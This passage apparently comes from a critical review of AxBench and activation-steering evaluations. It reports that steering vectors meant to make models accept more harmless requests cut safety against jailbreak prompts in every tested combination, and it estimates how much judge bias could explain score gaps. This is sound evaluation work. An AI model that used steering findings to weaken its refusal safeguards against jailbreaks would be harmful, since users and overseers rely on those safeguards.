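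They compared five steering methods, including the difference in means, a linear probe and ReFT-r1, using 256 training examples. In the results below, the training data or the method itself was explicitly designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Each cell gives the unsteered score, from 0 to 1, followed by the range of changes across the five methods. Safety is 1 minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content:

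| Model | Accepts harmless requests | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama-3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma-2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04 for all) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

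Steering achieved its aim in all 20 combinations of model and method. Safety on ordinary harmful requests fell by an average of 0.01, but when the requests used jailbreaks, safety fell in every combination, by an average of 0.16. A researcher who measured only steering success and safety on ordinary harmful requests would have concluded that the steering was safe.

Even the intended effect didn't always appear in a second test. A vector trained by gradient descent raised the share of harmless requests that Llama-8B accepted by 4 percentage points on the main test set, but lowered it by 21 points on a separate set.

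Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserves general abilities, whereas Bao and colleagues found that full-sequence vectors nearly eliminated correct arithmetic. The difference may come from the task, since making a model accept a request may require a smaller change than making it mention casinos in every answer. Goyal and Daumé's arithmetic test was also less sensitive. Without steering, Gemma-2B solved none of the problems, so its score could not fall, and Qwen-7B solved only 19%.

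The design of the refusal tests can be reused for content concepts, although the numbers don't carry over. For a gambling vector, a test of related behaviour could include requests for help with a gambling addiction. A reply that recommends a casino would contain the concept, stay on topic and read well, so it could earn a 2 on all three grades. A robustness test could repeat the requests with long or misleading prompts. For a biochemistry vector, the obvious related behaviour to test is the accuracy of advice about medicines.

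AxBench's designers could reasonably reply that they set out to test whether steering works at all, and that other tests can measure side effects, as Yang and colleagues did with their eleven measures on AxBench concepts. But a general set of measures can't include the related behaviour for every concept, because the behaviour that matters for gambling differs from the one for biochemistry. Someone would have to write a separate test for each of the 500 concepts or have a language model write them, and using a model would bring back the problem of one model in several roles.

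### What a difference in scores shows

Random error is only one reason to doubt a gap between two methods. The judge could also make more mistakes on one method's answers than on the other's. A rough calculation shows how much this would matter. Suppose every successful answer scores 1.5, which is the score for two grades of 2 and one of 1. Dividing a gap by 1.5 then gives the share of answers that the judge would have to misgrade in one method's favour to create the whole gap:

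| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePS vector and difference in means, Gemma-2-9B | 0.892, 0.322 | 0.570 | 38% |
| Prompting and RePS vector, Gemma-2-9B | 1.075, 0.892 | 0.183 | 12% |
| RePS and language-modelling vectors, Gemma-2-9B | 0.892, 0.788 | 0.104 | 7% |
| Prompt-only vector and prompting, Qwen2.5-32B | 1.102, 1.060 | 0.042 | 3% |

These percentages refer to the difference between the judge's error rates on the two methods, not to its total error rate. If the judge missed 14% of both methods' successes, the gap between their scores would shrink by 14%, but their ranking would stay the same.

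Judge error is very unlikely to explain the first gap. Only a strong bias could explain the second, and GPT-4o-mini's familiarity with its own training answers should, if anything, have raised the score of the vector, which still scored lower. The third gap is well outside random error, and both vectors learned from the same concept answers, but a modest bias towards one style of answer could account for much of it. The fourth gap is within random error even if the judge is perfect.

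If two methods were tested with the same concepts, length limit and judge, a large gap between their scores is good evidence that the higher-scoring method more often produces readable, on-topic answers that contain the concept. That method could still score lower on some types of concept, such as code. The gap also doesn't show that the steered model is accurate or safe, because none of the grades measures either.
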